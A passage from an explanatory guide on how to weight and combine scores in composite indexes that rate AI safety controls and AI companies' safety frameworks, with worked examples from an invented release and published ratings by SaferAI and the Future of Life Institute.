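Statisticians can also calculate weights from the scores themselves. Principal component analysis finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation between cases, so it tends to give more weight to indicators that rise and fall together.

This can suit country statistics, because there are well over a hundred countries, and income, schooling and health partly reflect the same underlying development. If several indicators agree, that is some evidence that they reflect this development, and an indicator that moves on its own may be mostly noise.

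Correlations between companies' scores are a poor basis for weighting safety controls. Only about a dozen companies publish enough to compare, so the correlations are unreliable. More importantly, a correlation between two controls shows that companies good at one tend to be good at the other, perhaps because they are large and rich. It doesn't show how much harm either control prevents. If every company neglects a control, its scores barely vary, so the method gives it almost no weight, even if it is the most dangerous gap in the industry. The method would also favour controls whose scores move together over one whose scores don't, although a developer may need a safeguard that fails on different cases from the others.

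Another approach, "benefit of the doubt", gives each case whichever weights make it look best. There is an argument for doing this with countries, because governments may legitimately pursue different goals and it would be unfair to penalise one for spending less on a goal it never adopted. In the invented release, the method would put all the weight on refusal training and return a score of 90. Statisticians normally limit how far the weights can move, but choosing the limits is much the same problem for the assessor as choosing the weights.

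### Counting the same control more than once

When every item on a checklist counts equally, splitting one control into several items gives it more weight, even if no one decided to change the weights. If an assessor replaces "message filters", one of eight items, with separate items for filtering requests, filtering answers and updating the filters, the list grows to ten items. Filters then make up 30% of the total instead of 12.5%, and have three times the weight of any other control.

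The split can decide the verdict. Suppose each new item gets the same score as the control it came from.

| Checklist | Share for the divided control | Average | Verdict at a pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight controls | 12.5% | 75 | Pass |
| Message filters divided into three | 30% | 77 | Pass |
| Weight security divided into three | 30% | 66 | Fail |

The release is the same in all three rows. The number of items often reflects how much people have written about a subject, or how easily they can break it into parts, so familiar controls tend to gain weight. Dividing weight security into three gives a more sensible answer here only because weight security happens to be the weak control.

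Nested weights solve most of this problem. The assessor gives each control a share of the total, then divides that share among the control's items. Adding an item reduces the shares of the other items in the same control but doesn't change the shares of the other controls.

Nesting doesn't help when the same weakness appears under two different controls. If weak identity checks let banned users return during the simulated misuse campaigns, they lower both the monitoring score and the identity check score, so the average counts the weakness twice. The assessor can score monitoring with the identity checks in place and leave identity checks out of the average, or test the two separately. Capability testing and independent review, which are also supporting controls, pose a similar problem.

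### Effective weight

A component's actual influence on an index can differ substantially from its assigned weight. For example, an index might give 50% weight to each of two unrelated scores, a filter score that typically varies by 5 points between systems and a security score that typically varies by 20. Variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so security accounts for 400 ÷ (400 + 25), or 94%, of the variation in the index.

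Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, proposed measuring this influence with a statistic called the correlation ratio. For a component score x and an index y, it is

S = Var(E[y | x]) ÷ Var(y).

The average index among cases with the same component score is E[y | x]. S is the variance of these averages across all cases, divided by the variance of the index. It is 1 if the component score fully determines the index, and 0 if the average index is the same at every component score. If the relation is a straight line, S is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient.

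S is a component's effective weight, though the S values of different components needn't add up to 1. When components rise and fall together, each one's S also includes some of the others' influence, so a component with a written weight of zero could still have a high S.

Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six indexes, including the UN's Human Development Index and two well-known university rankings. In many cases, an indicator's stated importance differed greatly from its measured influence. The builders often couldn't have fixed this by changing the weights, because the indicators were correlated in such a way that no set of positive weights would have produced the intended balance.

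*Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method of searching for the weights that bring each indicator's influence on the index closest to what the builder intended. The paper tests the method on the Resource Governance Index, the Good Country Index and the Water Retention Index. It also separates an indicator's own effect on the index from the effect of other indicators correlated with it, which helps a builder see whether the indicator adds anything.

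Effective weight describes an index across a group of cases, so it is useful for checking a ranking of companies. An assessor can't use it to judge whether a single release is safe, because one release has no variation to measure, and should look at the exchange rates instead.

### SaferAI's ratings of twelve frameworks

The most detailed public example of nested weights comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated the written frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

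- **Risk identification:** finding known and unknown risks and working out how they could lead to harm
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** setting a limit on acceptable risk and turning it into measurable thresholds
- **Risk treatment:** choosing safeguards and checking that they work
- **Risk governance:** deciding who is responsible, who can object and who checks

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject adequately but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. In a few places, the team used the higher of two scores instead of their average, for example when strong outside verification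 could replace a company's own proof that its safeguards were sufficient.

In the latest version, the totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining those scores with the usual weights. The ceiling was 54%, so a company could score three times the median by copying practices its competitors had already adopted. The gap between median and ceiling was widest in governance (20% and 75%), followed by treatment (21% and 54%), identification (16% and 47%), and analysis (17% and 39%).

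An earlier version of the study gives the scores for each company.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 25% | 38% | 39% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 42% | 25% |
| Meta | 23% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 18% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 27% | 19% |
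| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 19% | 17% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The totals match the plain average of the four dimensions, allowing for rounding. The peer ceiling in that version was 52%, partly because it listed the ceiling for risk analysis as 30%. The component scores for risk analysis in that version combine to about 39%, the figure in the latest version.

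Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on governance. OpenAI is ahead on the average of the other three dimensions, by 31.7% to 29.3%. If governance has weight g and the others share the rest equally, the two companies tie when

49g + 29.3 × (1 − g) = 39g + 31.7 × (1 − g),

which gives a g of about 19%. Below that, OpenAI comes first. The figures in the table are rounded, and recalculating from the individual criteria moves the tie to about 15%. Either way, somebody who thought governance deserved 10% of the total would rank the companies differently, and 10% is hardly an eccentric choice.

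The effective weights are less equal than the written ones. Measured by each score's squared correlation with the average of the four scores, they are about 0.77 for treatment, 0.73 for governance, 0.67 for identification and 0.54 for analysis. Treatment has about 1.4 times the influence of analysis on how the companies compare. Twelve companies are too few for a precise estimate, but it makes sense that analysis has less influence, because its scores range only from 5% to 30%.

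Nesting keeps a category's weight from depending on how many criteria it contains. If all 65 criteria counted equally, governance would have 31% of the total because it has 20 criteria, and identification would have only 14% because it has nine. Nesting also limits the combined weight of related criteria. Three criteria cover whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, first in words, then partly in numbers and then fully in numbers. Together they count for 7% of the total (25% × 35% × 80%), however many steps SaferAI divides the question into.

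But several layers of percentages make it hard to see how much each criterion counts toward the total. Justifying which risks a framework leaves out counts for 25% × 40% × 50%, or 5%. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 25% × 65% × 20%, or 3.25%. Stelling and colleagues say they set the weights according to each criterion's "importance for effective risk management". They probably did not intend to give the justification more weight than the halting policy.

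All twelve companies in the table scored 0% on giving a fully numerical risk tolerance, so a method that weights criteria by how much scores vary would ignore this one. Yet Stelling and colleagues consider the lack of explicit tolerances one of the industry's main weaknesses.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and that the scoring involves judgment. A company may also do more or less than it has written down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. High ratings could also encourage companies to promise safety without delivering it.

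The scoring standard can matter more than the weights. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an earlier set of SaferAI's scores for risk analysis. The weights were the same as in the table above, but many criteria required companies to have covered "most" risks, while the later versions required "all" of them. Google DeepMind's score fell from 31% to 18% between the two sets, and OpenAI's from 34% to 25%. Some companies may also have changed their frameworks in the meantime, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The institute used SaferAI's ratings as evidence for its own index, so anyone who averages the two organisations' results from that period counts some of SaferAI's judgments twice.

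## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

The eight controls in the invented release score 90, 85, 80, 70, 30, 75, 85 and 85. Their average is 75, above the pass mark of 70, although 7 of 10 simulated thefts of the model weights succeeded. Changing how much each control counts would change how many points on the other controls make up for that result, but a different formula can change whether they make up for it at all. Depending on the rule that combines them, the same eight scores give results from 75 down to 30.

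### Three means and the lowest score

Most composite indexes use an arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by how many there are. A geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. A harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. The weakest-link rule uses only the lowest score.

| Rule | Formula for n equally weighted scores | Invented release | Same release with no weight security | Compensability |
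|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) ÷ n | 75.0 | 71.3 | Full, at a fixed exchange rate |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 71.7 | 0 | Partial, and more costly as the low score falls |
| Harmonic mean | n ÷ (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ) | 66.7 | 0 | Partial, and more costly still |
| Weakest-link rule | lowest of x₁ … xₙ | 30 | 0 | None |

If the controls have unequal weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the three means become w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ, and 1 ÷ (w₁/x₁ + … + wₙ/xₙ). The weakest-link rule does not use weights.

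The release passes on the arithmetic and geometric means and fails on the other two rules. The OECD handbook describes the geometric mean as an in-between solution that lets high scores offset low ones, but less than the arithmetic mean does. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

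With the geometric mean, an extra point also raises the result more when it is added to a low score. One more point on the second indicator raises the first country's result by 19%, while one more point on any indicator raises the second country's by only 4%. According to the handbook, countries with some very low scores would probably prefer the arithmetic mean, and a developer with poor weight security would have the same reason to prefer it.

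If the two scores have equal weights, a point on weight security is always worth one point on refusal training in an arithmetic mean. In a geometric mean, it is worth the refusal training score divided by the weight security score. With weight security at 30 and refusal training at 90, that is three points. In a harmonic mean, it is worth the square of that ratio, or nine points. The rough estimate of yearly risk in the previous section implies that it should be worth about 17 points, so all three means undervalue weight security in this release.

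The three means are all power means, which raise each score to a power p, average the results and take the pth root. The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. As p falls towards −∞, the result approaches the lowest score. A p of about −1.6 would give the exchange rate of 17. But an assessor could choose that value only after estimating the risk on each route, and those estimates would be more useful than the index.

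According to the OECD handbook, an arithmetic mean is valid only if the trade-off between any two indicators stays the same whatever the scores of the others. If that condition fails, no choice of weights makes the mean valid. The handbook describes the condition as unrealistic for ecosystems, citing laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Layered safeguards break the condition too, because better refusal training prevents more harm when the filters behind it are poor.

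### One bad score among many

A geometric mean penalises imbalance heavily when there are two components. System A in the first section, which scored 9 for its filter and 1 for weight security, has an arithmetic mean of 5, a geometric mean of 3 and a harmonic mean of 1.8. The penalty shrinks as the number of controls grows. In the next table, which is also invented, one control scores 30 and all the others score 80.

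| Number of controls | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 43.6 | 30 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 62.6 | 56.5 | 30 |
| 8 | 73.8 | 70.8 | 66.2 | 30 |
| 16 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 30 |

With 16 controls, even the harmonic mean is above 70. So under any of the three means, a developer could make a serious weakness count for less by adding controls that don't address it.

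In the invented release, the security score could fall to 25 before the geometric mean dropped below the pass mark. Three quarters of the simulated thefts would then succeed. The harmonic mean is stricter, but it would still allow a pass with a security score just above 36, at which almost two thirds of the thefts would succeed.

The geometric mean is much more sensitive to changes in a score near zero. If weight security fell from 30 to 1, the result would drop from 71.7 to 46.9. If it then fell from 1 to 0, the result would drop to 0. That one-point drop, a difference of one theft in a hundred, would lower the result almost twice as much as the 29-point drop before it. An assessor who uses this rule has to be sure that a zero means there is no protection, rather than that nobody found evidence of protection.

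In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to three components, health, education and income. A hypothetical country with 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income would get 0.70 under the old rule and 0.62 under the new one.

In some indexes, switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean hardly changes the ranking. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, first with an arithmetic mean of six categories and then with a geometric mean. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.982. The largest move was Italy's, from 24th to 29th, and the top two and bottom two jurisdictions kept their places. Jurisdictions that scored well in one category tended to score well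 in the others, so few had the uneven scores that a geometric mean penalizes.

But a different rule can change verdicts even when the ranking stays stable. Rost also sorts jurisdictions into tiers, and eight jurisdictions reach the "partially prepared" tier, which starts at 40 points. Recalculating their results from the published category scores with a geometric mean puts Australia, Canada and France below 40 and leaves Japan and Germany less than half a point above it. A release decision is more like the tiers than the ranking because it depends on whether a score reaches a fixed threshold.

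### Gates and caps

A gate sets a minimum score for one control, so high scores on other controls can't make up for a low score on that one. The release passes only if the gated control reaches its minimum and the combined score reaches the pass mark. With a gate of 50 on weight security, the invented release fails because it scores 30 on that control, however much the other seven controls improve.

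In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proved that any weighted average, used alone, can rank a system that fails completely on a critical component above one that doesn't. The paper covers software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a lost minus sign does more damage than a misspelt word. If system A gets full marks on everything except one critical component with weight w, where it gets zero, its average is 1 − w. If system B gets the same score on every component, just below 1 − w, A has the higher average.

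If eight controls each have equal weight w, a release that scores zero on one of them can still average up to 1 − w, or 87.5%. A release with seven perfect controls and no model-weight security would therefore score higher than one with 87% on every control. Lonkar would use averages to rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, but not to decide whether they meet them.

His acceptance rule multiplies a series of conditions, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false:

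pass = [S ≥ τ] × [U₁ ≤ η₁] × [U₂ ≤ η₂] × …

S is the combined score and τ is the pass mark. For each gate, η is the highest error rate the assessor will tolerate, and U is the highest error rate consistent with the test results at a chosen confidence level. If any factor in the product is zero, the whole product is zero.

The use of U instead of the measured error rate means that a control can fail for lack of testing. If n independent trials produce no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

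U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

To show that its weight security deserves a score of at least 70, the developer of the invented release would have to stop nine simulated thefts out of nine. A score of at least 90 would require stopping 29 out of 29, and showing that fewer than one theft in a thousand succeeds would require 2,995 trials without a failure. An untested control can't pass, so the developer gains nothing by skipping the tests.

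Lonkar warns that trials are often less independent than they look, as when many invoices in a test come from the same supplier. Thirty simulated thefts by one team with one method would have the same problem. He also points out that if each of several limits has 95% confidence, we can't be 95% confident that all of them are correct. This matters to anyone relying on the whole set of limits. It matters less for the verdict, because the release has to pass every gate, and a control that truly falls short still has at most a 5% chance of passing its own.

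A cap leaves the control in the average but limits the result:

result = lower of S and c, if the named control scores below t.

A cap on the overall score can prevent a release only if it is below the pass mark. If the overall score is capped at 60 whenever weight security is below 40, the invented release gets 60 and fails. If the cap were 72, the release would still pass with a slightly lower score.

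Medicare, the American public health insurer, adopted a mild cap for its 2026 hospital star ratings. A hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get at most four of the five stars, however well it does on measures like patient experience and readmissions. Four stars is still a good rating, so the cap doesn't warn patients away. That may be reasonable for a rating that people use to choose between hospitals, most of which will stay open anyway, but it would be too weak for deciding whether to open a hospital.

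Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars sold in Europe, requires a car to reach a minimum in each of several areas of safety to earn a given number of stars, and the minimums rise with the number of stars. Strong protection in a crash can't make up for missing the minimum in another area. This is close to a weakest-link rule, except that Euro NCAP can set a different standard for each area. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI describes its minimum standard for model safeguards as a floor and doesn't treat a model that meets it as certified secure.

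### Comparing two cases at a time

Giuseppe Munda supplied the OECD handbook's material on combining scores, which includes a method that avoids exchange rates between indicators without relying on the lowest score. In this method, called pairwise outranking, the assessor compares two cases at a time and counts the indicators on which each does better. A case ranks above another if it does better on more than half of the indicators, by any margin.

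The idea goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who applied it to elections in 1785. In one of the handbook's examples, 21 indicators each rank four countries. Country a comes first on eight indicators, more than any other country, but last on the other 13. Country c comes first on only six, but it ranks highest because it beats a by 13 indicators to 8, b by 11 to 10 and d by 14 to 7.

This method ignores the size of a win or loss on each indicator, so a huge win on one can't make up for a loss on another. The weights can therefore express how important each indicator is, rather than how much of one is worth a given amount of another. The method also only requires that the scores on each indicator can be ranked, so it suits letter grades.

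Sometimes the comparisons form a cycle. In an example with 60 indicators, which the handbook takes from Condorcet, a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. One solution is to choose the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. Here that ranking is b, c, a, which agrees with 104 of the 180.

Outranking needs at least two cases, but a release decision concerns only one, so an assessor can compare the release with a minimum acceptable profile. If the profile has 70 for each control, the invented release wins on six controls, ties on identity checks and loses on weight security. It ranks above the profile by six to one, and would do so even if its weight security score were zero. The method prevents a high score on one control from making up for a low score on another, but it lets a majority of controls override one that should be decisive. Some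 versions add a veto, under which a large enough loss on any one indicator prevents a case from ranking above another. With a veto at 30 points, the release's 40-point loss on weight security would prevent it from ranking above the profile, so the veto would act as a gate.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Seven reviewers used absolute standards to grade only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It published enough detail for readers to try other rules for combining the scores.

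Averaging the grades that reviewers give the same domain helps to cancel out individual errors, because the reviewers are trying to measure the same thing. But the domains are different things, so averaging across them lets a company make up for weakness in one with strength in another.

On the institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A− 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. The table recombines the published letter grades for each domain.

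| Company | Published grade and score | Arithmetic mean of letters | Geometric mean of letters | Lowest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 1.95 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.05 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | 0.57 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | 0.68 | 0 | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 0.45 | 0 | F |
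| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 0.23 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 0.12 | 0 | F |

Under the weakest-link rule, Anthropic loses its lead over OpenAI, and both get a D+. Google DeepMind gets a D and the other six companies fail. Existential safety is the lowest domain, or tied for lowest, for all nine companies, so the rule gives the same result as grading them on that domain alone. That domain has four of the index's 37 indicators.

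Someone who considers plans for controlling far more capable AI a prerequisite for everything else might accept that result. The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers judged the industry's attempts in this domain "entirely inadequate", and a reader who saw only a C+ would not know that. But the rule also makes the other five domains irrelevant, so Meta, with a C− for its safety framework, gets the same F as Mistral, which failed five domains.

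The geometric mean gives the top three nearly the same results as the arithmetic mean and gives everyone else zero. Much of that gap comes from the grading scale. The letters only approximate the underlying scores, and the institute appears to round down, since 2.66 counts as a C+ even though it is very close to 2.7, where a B− starts. If so, an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral's published score of 0.33 implies a total of about 2 points over six domains. Its one D− contributes less than 1 point, so its five Fs must add up to about 1. If an F counted as 0.35, the middle of its range, Meta's geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.99.

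Rounding also affects the arithmetic mean. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in the published scores but behind it when a reader averages the letter grades. Under pairwise comparison, xAI outranks Z.ai even though its published score is lower, because xAI has the higher letter in two domains and the lower letter in only one. In that domain, current harms, Z.ai has a C− and xAI an F, but pairwise comparison doesn't count the size of the margin.

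A weakest-link rule can find the weakest component only among those someone has scored. As the first section noted, the institute can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights. A company with the same main problem as the invented release could therefore get good grades in every domain.

### Refusals, usefulness and worst cases

Combining scores is easier to justify when improving one component tends to worsen another, as with refusals and usefulness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's safety index on 1 December. The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. Refusals get more weight because the index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns. It covers five evaluations, including one that tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks.

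The type of mean matters here as well as the weights. Suppose refusals had a weight of two thirds, a figure invented for this example. A model that refused everything would get 67 on a weighted arithmetic mean, and 0 on a geometric or harmonic one. HiveTrace uses an unweighted harmonic mean in its leaderboard of guard models, which check messages for harmful content. If a is the share of harmful content the guard catches and b is the share of safe content it lets through, the score is

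2ab ÷ (a + b).

A guard that caught 99% of harmful content but let through only 20% of safe content would have an arithmetic mean of about 60 and a harmonic mean of about 33. With just two components, the harmonic mean is strict enough to give an unusable guard a low score. HiveTrace also uses harmonic means to combine related datasets, so that good results on easy datasets can't hide a poor result on a hard one.

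The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* rates 18 models on four risks from the EU code. Its worst-case option, mentioned in the first section, is only partly a weakest-link rule. It takes the lowest score among the versions of each question, so a safe answer to one version can't make up for an unsafe answer to another. But it then averages these scores across questions, so good results on one question can still make up for bad results on another.

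Scores fall by 14 to 37 points under this option. Random lapses alone can cause a drop that large, even if all versions of a question are equally hard. A model that answers each version safely 90% of the time, independently of the others, would answer all five versions of a question safely only 59% of the time, a fall of 31 points. Whether the lowest score is a fair measure depends on the attacker. Someone who can rephrase a request as often as they like will benefit from every lapse, so the lowest score is the relevant one. If the attacker's account is banned after the first attempt, the average is more accurate.

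Users of the dashboard can also take account of how capable a model is. If s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is a weight the user chooses, the result is

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

With a safety score of 80, a capability score of 60 and a weight of one half, the result is √(80 × (100 − 60)), or about 57. A more capable model scores lower for the same behaviour, which is also the reasoning behind tiers. The formula fails at the extreme, because a model with a capability score of 100 gets zero for any weight above zero, even if it never does anything unsafe.

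### Problems with the weakest-link rule

The weakest-link rule treats System A and the invented release strictly, but using it everywhere would discard most of what the assessor has learned. The release gets 30 under this rule, and it would still get 30 if the other seven controls also scored 30. A developer who improved all seven would not raise the release's score.

The rule also compares scores that measure different things. If the developer raised weight security to 80, the lowest score would be the 70 for identity checks. The overall result would then depend on a control that does not stop attackers by itself.

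When layers back each other up, the developer can raise the overall score under this rule by removing protection. Suppose the developer added another filter that stopped 20% of dangerous requests. The filter could only help, since an attempt must get past every layer. But its score of 20 would become the overall score, and the developer could get back to 30 by switching it off.

Measurement error creates another problem. Suppose that all eight controls truly deserve 80, and that each measured score is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 points of that. The average will be close to 80. The expected lowest score is

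70 + 20 ÷ (8 + 1) ≈ 72.

With 20 controls it would be about 71. A developer that tests more controls will tend to get a lower result, even if all the controls are equally good, because each extra measurement is another chance of an unluckily low score.

A better approach is to set gates for the few controls whose failure alone would make harm possible, and to publish the full profile of scores beside the verdict. For the invented release, the profile would list all eight scores with their evidence and show that weight security had failed its gate. Readers could see that the other seven controls were much stronger, and anyone who disagreed with the rule could apply another, as in the table of company grades above.

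Gates don't remove measurement error. If the eight controls, each with a true score of 80, had gates at 75, each would have a 25% chance of failing because of measurement error, and there would be about a 90% chance that at least one failed. This is a reason to have few gates and to test the gated controls thoroughly. Lonkar's confidence limits make a wrongful pass less likely, but a wrongful failure more likely unless the developer runs more trials.

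### Matching the rule to the relation

The right rule depends on how the controls relate to each other on a route to harm. Refusal training, filters and account monitoring score 90, 85 and 80, an average of 85, but together they stop about 95% of attempts under the earlier assumption that 5% pass all three. The average therefore understates the protection these layers provide together. Averaging all the release's controls also overstates its overall safety, because the scores for these layers offset poor weight security. The assessor should replace the three scores with one based on their joint miss rate.

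For prerequisites, the choice is between taking the lowest score and multiplying the scores. The lowest score is a good guide if thieves can choose where to attack, because they will probably look for the weakest point. Accidental failures, however, can happen in any part. If security depends on three parts that each hold 90% of the time and fail independently, all three hold only about 73% of the time. Taking the lowest score would give 90%, so it isn't always the most cautious choice.

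Supporting controls shouldn't add points to the total. The effect of identity checks, for example, belongs in the monitoring score. Capability testing and independent review determine how far anyone can trust the other scores. If the capability tests drew out only 40% of what the model could do, and the safeguards were therefore built for the wrong tier, a high filter score would not make up for the mistake. A cap is suitable here because it limits what the assessor may conclude from the other scores.

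For separate routes to harm, the rule should add the risks instead of the scores. In the starting case, the yearly risk was about 0.5% from misuse and 2% from theft, or 2.5% in total. Averaging the two would give about 1.3%, half the total. Using only the worst route would give 2%, which is close enough here. But with ten independent routes of 2% each, that method would still give 2%, while the chance of harm through at least one route would be about 18%.

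| Relation between the controls | Suitable rule | In the invented release |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that back each other up on one route | One score for the whole group: 100% minus the joint miss rate | Refusal training, filters and monitoring together stop about 95% of attempts |
| Prerequisites | A gate for each; take the lowest score if attackers can pick their target, or multiply if failures are independent accidents | Weight security scores 30 and fails a gate of 50 |
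| Supporting controls | No points of their own; adjust the scores they affect, and cap the result if they are weak | Identity checks count through monitoring; poor capability testing would cap the result |
| Separate routes to harm | Estimate each route's risk and add the risks, with a limit for each route and for the total | 0.5% from misuse and 2% from theft make 2.5% a year |

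## Testing whether the verdict holds

The invented release averages 75 against a pass mark of 70, but another competent assessor could have scored some controls differently, chosen other weights or used another rule. Before anyone relies on the verdict, the assessor should find out which of these choices would reverse it.

Uncertainty analysis estimates how much a result could vary across all the defensible choices, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the variation. An assessor needs both, because knowing that a verdict could change is little help without knowing which choices to settle first. In *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (2005), a forerunner of the OECD handbook, Nardo, Saisana and colleagues noted that index builders did uncertainty analysis more often than sensitivity analysis and almost always treated the two separately.

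### Drawing the choices at random

The guide sets out a procedure that works for almost any index:

1. List the choices behind the result. They include which indicators to use, how to fill gaps in the data, how to rescale the scores, how to set the weights, and which formula to use.
2. Give each choice its defensible options, or a range of values, and decide how likely each one is.
3. Draw one option for every choice at random.
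4. Recompute the result and record the verdict.
5. Repeat this thousands of times.
6. Count how often the verdict changes, and work out which choices the changes depend on.

The assessor varies all the choices at once because some affect the verdict only in combination. For example, a different set of weights might change the verdict under a geometric mean but not under an arithmetic mean, and an assessor who changed one choice at a time could miss this.

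The choices within each draw also have to make sense together. A geometric mean can't use standardised scores, for example, because some of them are negative. When several experts have proposed weights, Nardo and colleagues draw one expert at random and use that person's whole set. Drawing each weight separately could produce a combination that no expert would defend.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

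The usual measures of sensitivity take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let Y be the result and Xᵢ one of the choices. The first-order index of that choice is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y).

To calculate the index for a choice, the assessor fixes that choice at one option and averages the result over all the other choices, then repeats this for each remaining option. The index is the variance of these averages as a share of the total variance. It is the same ratio as the effective weight of an indicator, applied to a choice instead of a score.

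The total index is

Sₜᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for every choice except Xᵢ. Here the assessor fixes everything else, measures how much the result still varies as Xᵢ changes, and averages that over all the settings of the other choices. The total index therefore includes interactions, the effects that a choice has only in combination with others. If the choices are independent, the first-order indices add up to 1 when there are no interactions and to less than 1 when there are.

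An assessor who can settle only one choice should settle the one with the highest first-order index, because that is expected to reduce the variance most. A choice with a total index of zero doesn't matter, so the assessor can pick any of its options.

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) presented this approach in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators*. They tried it on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, such as patents and years of schooling. Nardo and colleagues worked through the same index for 23 countries. They varied the rule for combining the indicators, using an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean, or a method that compares countries in pairs. Their result, Y, was the average number of places countries moved from their original ranks.

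| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for combining the indicators | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Leaving out one indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Which expert's weights to use | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Method of setting the weights | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Method of rescaling | 0.000 | 0.008 |

Countries moved almost three places on average. The rule had the largest effect by itself, but the first-order indices add up to only about 0.5, so interactions caused the rest of the variation. The Netherlands' average rank ranged from 6th to 16th, depending on the combination of rule and weighting method.

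When Nardo and colleagues kept the arithmetic mean and varied everything else, the ranking became fairly robust. Filling in missing data made almost no difference, even though one method gave Malaysia an unrealistic number of patents. Nardo and colleagues concluded that "there is not much hope that a robust index will emerge" if its builders disagree about the rule for combining indicators.

### Two stable verdicts that contradict each other

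For the invented release, suppose each of the eight scores has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere from 10 points too low to 10 points too high. The average passes in about 99% of random draws, because high and low errors mostly cancel. With a gate of 50 on weight security, the release fails in every draw, because a score of 30 can't rise above 40.

The two rules give contradictory verdicts, and each verdict almost never changes when the scores are varied. An assessor who tested only the scores would report near certainty under either rule without learning whether the rule was right.

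The next table shows more tests of the same release. The weights are equal except in the third row, where the other seven controls share the remaining weight equally.

| Rule | What varies | Draws that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Each score independently, by up to 10 points | 99% |
| Arithmetic mean | All scores together, by the same amount up to 10 points | 75% |
| Arithmetic mean | Weight on security, from 5% to 30% | 69% |
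| Geometric mean | Each score independently, by up to 10 points | 70% |
| Harmonic mean | Each score independently, by up to 10 points | 17% |
| Arithmetic mean with a gate of 50 on security | Each score independently, by up to 10 points | 0% |

The second row matters because scoring errors often have a common cause. If one assessor scored all eight controls too generously, the errors would add up instead of cancelling out. Assuming that scoring errors are independent can make a verdict seem firmer than it is, just as assuming that safeguards fail independently overstates the protection from layering them.

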